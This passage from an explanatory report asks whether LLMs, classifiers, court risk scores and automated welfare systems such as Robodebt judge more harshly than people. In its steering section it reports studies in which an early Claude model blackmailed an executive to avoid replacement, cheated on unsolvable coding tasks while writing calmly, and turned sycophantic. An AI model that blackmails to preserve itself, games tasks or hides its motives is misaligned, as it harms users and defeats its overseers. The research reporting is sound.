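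The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were closer to people overall than GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 were. They responded more to the price of punishing and were less all-or-nothing. However, they relied more on emotion than people did. Liu and colleagues estimated how much each factor contributed to the decisions, and found that how good or bad the participant felt accounted for 43% in o3-mini, 41% in DeepSeek-R1 and 21% in people. As punishing became more expensive, emotion had less influence on people but more on the reasoning models.

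### Turning emotions up and down inside a model

A stronger test is to change the emotion-like state directly and see whether the behaviour changes, without asking the model about its feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues did roughly this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions, such as anger and calm, and recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories. To get a pattern for anger, they took the average activity for the angry stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions.

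The patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller for back pain, the patterns' activity depended on whether the dose was safe or dangerous, even though the messages differed only in the number. Researchers can add a pattern to the network's activity or subtract it, which they call steering.

Sofroniew and colleagues measured how steering affected "harshness", by which they mean unnecessary criticism or negativity. The model became harsher when they turned up anger, fear or desperation, or turned down happiness, love or calm. In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. The unsteered model disagreed politely. With love turned down it was blunter, and with calm turned down it swore at the user, said the user was having a mental breakdown and told them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist.

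These results partly support the popular claim, because the model became harsher when it had less of something like affection. But it also became harsher when it had more of something like anger. Turning up happiness, love or calm made the model more sycophantic, meaning more willing to tell users what they wanted to hear. With love turned up, for example, it praised the painter's gift. The harshness in this experiment was in the model's tone. A judge can be rude and still impose a short sentence, so the experiment doesn't show that an angrier model would choose more severe penalties.

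In a second experiment, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Slightly more desperation raised this to 72%, while slightly more calm reduced it to zero. A little anger also increased blackmail, but a lot made the model expose the affair to the whole company, so it lost its leverage over the executive.

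Steering can also change a model's behaviour without showing in what it writes. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. When they steered it towards desperation, it cheated far more often, sometimes while writing calmly and methodically. So a model that reports no anger may still be acting on something like it.

Other researchers have steered different models. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) used a pattern for generosity in the trust game, where an investor decides how much money to give another player, hoping to get some back. The model normally invested 16.4% of its money. Strengthening the pattern raised that share to 43.2%, and reversing the pattern lowered it to 2.8%. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), steering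 with anger or fear made a model that interprets images more likely to answer "dangerous", and steering with happiness made it more likely to answer "safe".

Steering a model toward an emotion doesn't always change its decisions the way the emotion would change a person's. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) found that steering shifted several small models' responses to ultimatum game offers in the same direction as people's. But the effects varied greatly between models and tasks, and some went slightly in the opposite direction.

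Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that Claude feels anything, and they note that the patterns they found differ from human emotion. A person who gets terrible news stays sad for a while, but these patterns mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The model also uses the same patterns for its own character, for the user and for people in stories.

### Does more reasoning make models less kind?

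Even if emotion-like states can make a model harsh, the first experiments on reasoning suggested that thinking a problem through made models more selfish rather than gentler. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones in several games. In the dictator game, the model has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players start with 100 points each, and each chooses whether to keep them or give them to the other, who receives double. Both end up with 200 if both give and 100 if both keep, but each does better by keeping, whatever the other does.

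The public goods game has the same structure with four players. Each can put 100 points into a common pot, which is doubled and shared equally. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of those points, so each player always ends up with more by keeping them, although everyone is better off if everyone contributes than if no one does. The table gives the results of 100 trials for each model, with the ordinary model first and the reasoning model second.

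| Models | Share given in dictator game | Gave in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

The selfish choice backfired when the game lasted ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also describes reasoning models as free-riders in public goods games.

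But a selfish model isn't necessarily harsh. Li and Shirado also let the models give up a few points to punish a player who had taken points from someone else. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in only 59. The observer gains nothing by punishing, so a model that maximizes only its own points has no reason to do it. The Gemini reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning counterpart, though reasoning made the DeepSeek and Claude models punish more in some games and less in others.

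Reasoning itself probably did not make the models selfish. OpenAI trained o1 and GPT-4o differently, so they differ in more than reasoning. When Li and Shirado told GPT-4o to work through a list of steps, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%, but in one trial the steps it wrote included ensuring its self-interest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was the same model with thinking switched on or off, remained highly cooperative.

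Newer models don't show a general decline in kindness. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. The share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the best predictor of that share was the model's developer. Thinking had little effect in models tested with and without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% of the time in one mode and 40% in the other, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 28.5% to 26.5% with thinking on.

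In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), three recent reasoning models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. They cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner and 18% of the time with an exploitative one. Overall, they cooperated about as much as Claude 3.5, the most cooperative of the three older models in the study.

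The newer models could still be unforgiving. The partner in these games had a face that showed joy, anger or regret. Older models cooperated more when the expression was friendly. The expression made no overall difference to the newer ones, although Gemini 3 still responded to it somewhat. In one game, Claude 4.6 wrote that its partner looked sorry for betraying it and that the remorse might be genuine. It punished the partner anyway, explaining that the partner might otherwise learn to betray it without consequences. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 84% of the time after the other player cooperated, but only 0.3% of the time after a betrayal.

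If the model's explanation is accurate, this strictness looks more like Schelling's bargaining strategy than outrage. So a language model can be uncompromising because of a calculation, as the popular claim predicts, or because of something that works like anger.

Reasoning doesn't remove the influence of emotion either. *Sparks of Rationality* found that reasoning made models more consistent and more inclined to maximise expected value, but also more sensitive to emotion when researchers induced it. A reasoning model told to be afraid almost never gambled, however good the odds. When told to be angry, it gambled more, even when the gamble was worth less on average than the guaranteed sum.

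### Are models more uncompromising in moral dilemmas?

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave LLMs dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose whom to hit. The models mostly shared people's preferences, such as saving humans before pets and more lives before fewer, but the strength of their preferences differed from people's. Takemoto suggested that the models might lean towards "more uncompromising decisions" than people. Similarly, the models in the punishment game shared the human dislike of unfairness but acted on it almost regardless of how severe the unfairness was.

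Those early models are now obsolete. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* extended the test to 52 models and found that the larger ones made choices fairly close to people's, although updating a model didn't always bring its choices closer.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) used more realistic dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. An earlier version, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, describes the first study, which compared several LLMs with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Cheung and colleagues found that the models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, but usually preferred to do nothing when a moral rule conflicted with better consequences. Affonso, citing the research, puts this omission bias at 45 percentage points for the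 models and 5 for people.

A system that only maximised welfare would not be biased toward inaction, because it would compare the results of acting and not acting. This bias also doesn't consistently make decisions harsher or more lenient. A model biased toward inaction would keep paying an existing benefit, which is lenient, but it might also leave a new claim unpaid.

A second study, with 490 people, found that most of the models also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. If a benefits agency used a model with a strong bias of this kind, it could get a "no" to both "Should we pay this late claim?" and "Should we refuse it?", so whether the claimant was paid would depend on how the question was worded. According to PsyPost, both biases also appeared in more everyday dilemmas, where people showed neither.

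Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. They argue that earlier conclusions about the moral judgements of LLMs can't be upheld. This is a reason to give large differences, such as the jump in punishment at a 16–14 split, more weight than small ones.

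### If the outrage is imitated

If a model's strictness comes partly from outrage it learned to imitate, then the popular claim that machines are harsh because they lack emotion has the cause backwards in those cases. The model would be punishing because it resembles an angry person. Telling it to be more emotional could make it stricter. An agency that asked a model to record its reaction to each case before deciding, perhaps hoping for more humane decisions, might get more refusals.

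Developers could try to reduce the anger. Anthropic's later training of Sonnet 4.5 had already weakened patterns such as spite and obstinacy, and strengthened gloomier and more reflective ones. But a warmer model may agree with whoever is talking to it. In a benefits office, that person would often be the official who enters the case, and the claimant might never interact with the model.

Imitated anger could also affect more defendants than a judge's anger does, and for longer. The Louisiana judges gave longer sentences for about a week after a football defeat, and those who had studied elsewhere hardly changed their sentencing. If a court system used one model for every case, a tendency to treat a small wrong like a large one would affect every defendant until somebody noticed and replaced the model.

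## Are trained classifiers and risk scores stricter than people?

Many programs that sort people are far simpler than an LLM. A classifier puts things into categories, such as "breaks the rule" and "doesn't break the rule", after training on examples that people have labelled. A risk score is usually a weighted sum of a few recorded facts about a person. Both are probably too simple to feel or imitate outrage, so if they are stricter than people, there must be another reason.

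### Describing a dog and judging it

One possible reason is the question developers ask the people who label the examples. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar in a meal or large size in a dog.

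The researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments for each code and recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. One group said whether each of the three features was present, without ever seeing the code. If they reported any feature, the researchers counted the item as a violation. A second group read the code and said whether each item broke it. Twenty people from each group looked at every item.

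Logically, both groups should have found the same number of violations. But the people who only described the items produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets.

An invented example shows how a gap of that size could affect one owner. Twenty people look at a photograph of a medium-sized Labrador, and 12 say it is large. Another 20 are asked whether the dog breaks a code that bans large dogs, and 9 say yes. If the developer goes by the majority, only the first group's answers make the dog a violation. A classifier trained on those answers learns to flag dogs of this size, so the owner gets a warning letter even though 11 of the 20 people who applied the code found no violation.

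Balagopalan and colleagues trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgements. The classifiers trained on descriptions were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items under every code. Using the wrong kind of label reduced accuracy about as much as discarding at least half the training data.

The people who applied the code reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often than the describers did, so the gap doesn't arise only because describers were asked about three features separately and had more chances to say yes. Telling the describers what the question was for, for example that the clothes should suit an office or school, did little to narrow the gap. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they are judging. A wrong verdict may hurt somebody in a way that a wrong description does not.

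That could be a mild form of compassion, although the participants were looking at photographs of strangers' lunches. Either way, a developer can fix the problem by training the classifier on people's verdicts. The classifier then learns the leniency in those verdicts without needing feelings.

It is unclear how many working systems have this fault, because few developers disclose how they collected their labels. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that developers routinely train on factual labels. Describing the facts first doesn't always make people harsher. They cite a study by Simon and Mahan in which jurors were less likely to convict if they had first estimated the probability that the defendant committed the act.

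### What would the jailed defendants have done?

The labels for court risk scores come from court and police records, which show whether a released defendant missed a hearing or was arrested again. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, and it makes it hard to say whether a judge or a score is too strict.

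Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants with the same risk score, and 18 of the 60 (30%) miss court or commit an offence. If the 40 in jail would have done so at the same rate, 12 of them would have missed court or offended, and the judge jailed the other 28 needlessly. But the judge knew things that the score left out. If the judge jailed those 40 because they had threatened witnesses, perhaps 30 would have missed court or offended, and the judge jailed only 10 needlessly. If the judge just disliked their manner, the judge could have jailed 28 or even more needlessly.

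Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe a second difficulty in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice. A decision to jail someone can reflect more than a prediction that they will offend, especially at sentencing, when a judge may also think the crime deserves prison. Researchers who treat every sentence as a prediction will count some deliberate choices as mistakes.

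### Less crime or fewer people in jail

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), the best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm, used differences between judges to deal with the missing outcomes. It studied bail decisions in courts that assign cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and how those people behave shows what the strict judges' detainees might have done. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

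In a simulation, a machine-learning model chose whom to release instead of the judges. If the model jailed as many people as the judges did, crime would fall by up to 24.7%. If it kept crime at the same level, the number of people in jail would fall by up to 41.9%. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court.

A court could achieve either figure, but not both. If judges jail 300 of 1,000 defendants and 100 of the other 700 fail to appear, a court using the model could at best jail 300 people and have about 75 fail to appear, or jail about 174 and have 100 fail to appear. The first option would make the system more accurate but no more lenient overall.

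The gains were possible because the judges were inconsistent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount that the judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. The judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, tending to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the risk range instead of concentrating on the riskiest, so much of their extra severity did little for safety.

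Even a model trained to copy the judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did, presumably because it applied their general policy consistently. Rambachan later analyzed the same data and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. An algorithm would improve on their decisions in the cases where they made those mistakes, but whether it should replace them in every case depended on how much weight one gives to each kind of error.

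### A score that recommended more cash bail than the judge

Kleinberg's model was never used to decide a real case, but American courts do use a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. It uses a defendant's age and criminal history to estimate how likely they are to miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of the score in Dane County, Wisconsin.

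In each of 1,891 cases, a judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets people go without paying a deposit. The researchers decided at random whether the judge would see the score and the accompanying recommendation. They calculated the recommendation in every case, so they could also compare it with the judge's decision in the 943 cases where the judge didn't see it. The table shows those cases.

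| Judge's decision, made without the score | Score favoured signature bond | Score favoured cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The judge required cash bail in 25% of these cases, while the recommendation was cash bail in 36%. When the judge's decision differed from the recommendation, the recommendation was harsher about two-thirds of the time.

Showing the judge the recommendation changed little. The judge agreed with it in about 76% of cases, up from about 70%, but still required cash bail in only 26%. There was no significant change in how often the judge required cash from someone who would have caused no trouble, or gave a signature bond to someone who then did.

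The score did not decide any case in the trial by itself, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the range within which its error rates would have fallen if it had. Following every recommendation would have produced substantially more false positives, meaning people who had to pay even though they would have caused no trouble. This was especially clear for defendants who were not white, even though the score does not use race. The number of people wrongly given a signature bond generally did not differ significantly.

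Someone who cares a lot about preventing crime might still accept the extra false positives, so Ben-Michael and colleagues varied how bad a needless demand for cash is compared with a mistaken release. With violent crime as the outcome, the judge did better even if the needless demand was only about a third as bad. For missed court dates, the needless demand had to be at least 1.63 times as bad for the judge to clearly do better. Below these thresholds the comparison was inconclusive, and they found no weighting between 1 to 100 and 100 to 1 at which the score clearly did better.

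They also gave Llama 3, an open LLM from 2024, the same facts the score used and told it to act as a judge in Dane County. Their instructions mentioned both the risk of unnecessary incarceration and the risks of release. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge, and the extra severity was again largely false positives. But it saw only 12 characteristics of each defendant, while the judge saw the defendant in person at a hearing, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have been harsher with the same information as the judge.

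Ben-Michael and colleagues also used only interim data from the trial, covering about 40% of the enrolled cases, and they present the results as an illustration of their method. Cash bail is an imperfect measure of severity, since some people pay it and go home, while others with a signature bond stay in jail because another authority wants them held. *Triage Score* (2026) uses another trial, in Utah, to evaluate and improve the same tool.

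### Whom did Virginia's judges spare?

Virginia introduced a risk score at sentencing in the early 2000s to keep many low-risk people convicted of nonviolent crimes out of jail and prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off, who were almost alike except for the recommendation. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

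But judges also gave longer sentences to people with high scores, so total incarceration for nonviolent crimes did not change. Reoffending did not clearly fall either. Judges gave an alternative to jail or prison to fewer than half of the people for whom the score recommended one.

Judges used their discretion to depart from the score, treating some groups more leniently and others more harshly. The *Online Appendix* to Stevenson and Doleac's published paper compares defendants who had the same score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. Young defendants received sentences about 23% shorter than older ones, and women's were about 12% shorter than men's. Married people and unemployed people also did slightly better than others, while Black defendants received sentences about 13% longer.

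Leniency towards young people is the most important of these differences. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so an accurate score counts youth against a defendant. Courts have long counted it in the defendant's favour because they consider young people less to blame. After Virginia introduced the score, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants, and their relative sentence length rose by 12%. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%.

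In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again simulated what would have happened if judges had strictly followed the score. They found that fewer people would have been incarcerated overall, but that young people, a group that people tend to pity, would have served longer sentences.

Something similar may happen with poverty. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about hypothetical defendants, sometimes with an estimate of how likely the person was to reoffend. The estimate lowered the probability of incarceration from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants but raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor ones. Perhaps it led judges to see poverty as a sign of danger rather than a partial excuse.

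A hard childhood or an immature mind can make someone less blameworthy but more likely to reoffend. A risk score measures only the likelihood of reoffending, which is a better reason to expect it to be harsh than its lack of feeling.

Scores can also make judges less severe. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders allowed longer sentences for people at high risk and offered no reductions for the rest, but sentences for sex offenders fell overall. In interviews with Stevenson and Doleac, many judges said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may protect judges from blame when someone they release reoffends.

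Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found support for this idea in a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. If the idea is right, human judges are severe partly because they worry about their own careers, a concern that machines do not have.

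### The judges who beat the algorithm

Virginia's judges may have overridden the score because they had other goals. Bail judges have less freedom to pursue other goals, because the law lets them consider only how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) therefore used bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city to test how good the judges' overrides were.

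They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how many of the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. Because the judge and the algorithm release the same number of people, the comparison measures how well each chooses whom to release, not how strict each is.

By this test, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

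The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Their release rates were spread evenly across the range, so as a group they were not especially lenient or strict. They were much less likely than their colleagues to have worked in law enforcement. They used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way as their colleagues, which suggests that their advantage came from information it did not have.

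In a survey about setting bail, the skilled judges gave more importance than the less skilled judges to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, and less to demographic factors such as race. They also more often released people on conditions such as treatment or counselling. A sympathetic judge might ask about a defendant's health and finances, but an unsympathetic judge could learn to ask about them too, and Angelova and colleagues did not measure sympathy.

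The less skilled judges were also more easily swayed by alarming events. After hearing the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to jail low-risk people in other cases. This had no detectable effect on the rate of misconduct. The Louisiana judges were similarly harsher after a football defeat, which also had nothing to do with the defendants.

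Judges may find it hard to get better at predicting reoffending because they seldom learn promptly whether they were right. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated an experiment in which ordinary people had predicted reoffending as well as an algorithm, and got almost the same result. But algorithms did better than people on three other datasets, especially when participants received no immediate feedback.

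### Why do the results differ?

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from where the cut-off was set. Angelova and colleagues had the algorithm release people at the same rate as the judge. Kleinberg and colleagues did much the same in the simulation in which crime fell. Neither comparison could have found the algorithm stricter, because the researchers had fixed the number of people it jailed.

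Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations as Dane County had set them. The county's formula combines the risk scores with local considerations, including how much misbehaviour the county will tolerate. Officials could have used the same scores to recommend cash bail in 25% of cases, as the judge did, which would have produced fewer false positives. The choice of cut-off, like the detention threshold *D*/*C*, depends on values. But the cut-off may not be the whole explanation, because a stricter one should also catch more of the people who go on to misbehave, and the trial found no reliable sign that it did.

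Judges and scores also work from different information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a judge may notice remorse or a gang tattoo, which the score's inputs don't include. The judge may also be tired or dislike how the defendant behaves in court. Using only the file therefore excludes some useful evidence along with some prejudice. In the city Angelova studied, this would have improved most judges' decisions but worsened those of the best judges.

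The tools also differ. Kleinberg and colleagues used a machine-learning model that combines many decision trees, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones, while the Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning tool in use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board, so the most impressive results come from a kind of model that courts hardly use.

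A more sophisticated model does not always predict much better. Virginia's score ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffends as riskier than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning alternative that used much more information, but it reached only 59%, according to the *Online Appendix*.

Courts may incarcerate fewer people when they adopt risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues, in which the odds of incarceration were 0.63 times as high with a score as without one. If 40% of defendants would have gone to jail without a score, about 30% would go to jail with one. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the true effect could be much smaller. Judges also still make the final decision, and the recommendations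 they reject may be the harshest ones.

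## Why did some automated benefit and fraud decisions turn out harsh?

In the Wisconsin and Virginia courts, judges could reject the risk score's recommendation. Some welfare agencies have left people much less chance to intervene. Governments in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan used computer systems to help accuse tens or hundreds of thousands of people of owing money or committing fraud, often wrongly. Inquiries, auditors and courts have traced much of the harshness to decisions that people made, so these cases are weaker evidence that machines are harsh than they first appear.

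### Australia's Robodebt

Many Australian benefits depend on how much the recipient earns each fortnight, but employers could report earnings to the tax office as a single total for the financial year. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services compared these totals with what recipients had declared. The public inquiry into the scheme, known as Robodebt, described the process in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). If the figures differed, the recipient had to explain why. If the recipient did not reply, or only confirmed the total, the system used a method called income averaging, which divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given.

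Suppose someone earns 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of a year, then loses the job and earns nothing while on benefits in the second half. Averaging over the year's 26 fortnights treats the person as earning $1,000 in each, although they earned $2,000 in each of the first 13 and nothing in the rest.

For example, an invented benefit might pay $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Someone out of work for 13 fortnights would be entitled to the full $500 each fortnight. If the department wrongly assumed they had earned $1,000 a fortnight, it would calculate their entitlement as $50 and demand back $450 for each fortnight, or $5,850 in total, even though they had declared everything correctly. It could also add a 10% penalty.

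The division is correct, but the assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight is often false. The assumption also contradicted the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income so that people got help when they needed it. A program that applied the law to the letter could not have found a debt here, so following the rules more strictly would have left Robodebt's victims better off.

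According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. The new scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken 43 years to review at the old pace. By late 2016, the department was sending out 20,000 letters a week.

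The system could work this fast because recipients now had to do the investigating. They had to show their earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Some letters went to old addresses, and in trials only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, 76% of people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

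The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. The Royal Commission found that keeping staff out of the process was critical to those savings. It also called removing the human element "a key factor in the harm" the scheme did (quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*).

But putting people back was not enough to make the scheme fair, because officials who have to apply an unlawful rule also produce unlawful debts, though more slowly. In 2015 the department ran a manual version that also used the tax data to raise a debt when a recipient did not respond. After the online system failed, the department hired many temporary staff to handle enquiries but kept using averaging until November 2019.

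### The people who defended Robodebt

Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In early 2015, officials told the responsible ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that reached Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change.

By January 2017, newspapers had reported demonstrably wrong debts and a young man's suicide. Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics. Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but the department corrected those cases and otherwise ignored the decisions. In August 2018, outside lawyers drafted advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody acted on it. The government gave way only after two recipients took it to the Federal Court.

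Some officials were also dishonest. In April 2025, the National Anti-Corruption Commission began investigating six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that one official intentionally misled another department while preparing the proposal in 2015. In 2017, another intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. The investigators found no corrupt conduct by the other four.

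The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that welfare fraud was minuscule, contrary to the impression ministers had given over the years. The minister who approved the proposal had described himself as a "welfare cop". The hostility in the scheme came from people, since the computer felt neither pity nor resentment towards recipients.

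The government has since refunded or cancelled the debts and paid about $112 million under a 2021 settlement. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026). Those who choose a fixed payment will get $1,750 or $1,000, depending mainly on whether the government took money they didn't owe. These payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who want an individual assessment, which can lead to a much larger payment, will have to wait until at least mid-2028. Some bereaved relatives can also claim, because the court accepted that there were many documented deaths connected to a Robodebt.

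### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' nursery or childminder fees in advance, based on the parents' estimates, and checks later. Over several years, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay large sums. A computer model helped choose whom to investigate, but a separate rule determined how much parents had to repay.

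The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and calculated a risk score from many indicators, including citizenship. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality discriminatory and illegal, according to the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, a body of constitutional law experts that advises European states. NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021) reports that, from at least 2016, the model also gave people with low incomes higher risk scores.

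A high risk score could seriously harm parents even before anyone established that they owed money. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch tax authority suspended the childcare benefits of parents the model had selected and then investigated them. Officials chose to suspend the benefits. They could have used the same score to decide whom to phone about a missing document.

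Under the Dutch "all or nothing" recovery rule, parents who could not prove part of their costs had to repay the whole year's allowance. If a family received €10,000 and could not show that it had paid €200 of its own contribution, it had to repay the full €10,000. Under a proportionate rule, it might have had to repay €200 or a little more. Some families had received around €30,000 a year and had to repay several years' worth.

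The law was strictly worded and had no workable hardship clause, but the Venice Commission concluded that officials could have read it differently. In 2009 the government's own legal adviser had recommended assessing each case individually and giving a reduced allowance to parents who had not paid their contribution. The tax authority chose the stricter reading. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the authority appealed, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled in its favour.

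In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and began to require proportionality. Parliament had not yet changed the law's wording, and the authority kept using the risk model until July 2020. Parents' legal position therefore improved because judges interpreted the same words differently, without any change to the computer system. The court later apologised for having taken "a strict line for too long", as quoted in DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims* (2021).

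Case managers at the Dutch authority also warned that the policy was causing families hardship, but the warnings either did not reach senior managers or made no difference to them. Internal instructions apparently told staff not to help the parents concerned. One anti-fraud team assumed that 80% of recipients were "bad", but it found no fraud at all in the investigation that later exposed the scandal. The authority also classed 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent. This proved unjustified in 94% of cases, sometimes because nobody had properly recorded a reason.

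Officials faced pressure to be tough. In 2013 the public learned that a criminal gang had been cheating the benefits system for years, and politicians demanded action. Officials also had a financial incentive. Amnesty International reports that the authority had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its fraud detection.

The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By the end of 2025, officials had assessed all the applications for compensation, more than 69,000 in total, according to a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Figures supplied to its upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2026), show that recognised victims received at least €30,000 and about €40,400 on average. The total came to more than €1.7 billion. In July 2026, the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) acknowledged questions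 in parliament about possible overcompensation.

Risk scores are still disputed. In an interim report, part of a state commission on discrimination called for an end to the government's current data-driven profiling, according to University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026). Cursor's *State Commission* reports that the commission repeated the call in its final report and gave the student finance agency's former fraud checks as an example.

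### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether unemployment claims were fraudulent. By August 2015, the system had produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). When the state first reviewed the system's findings, it found an error rate of 93%.

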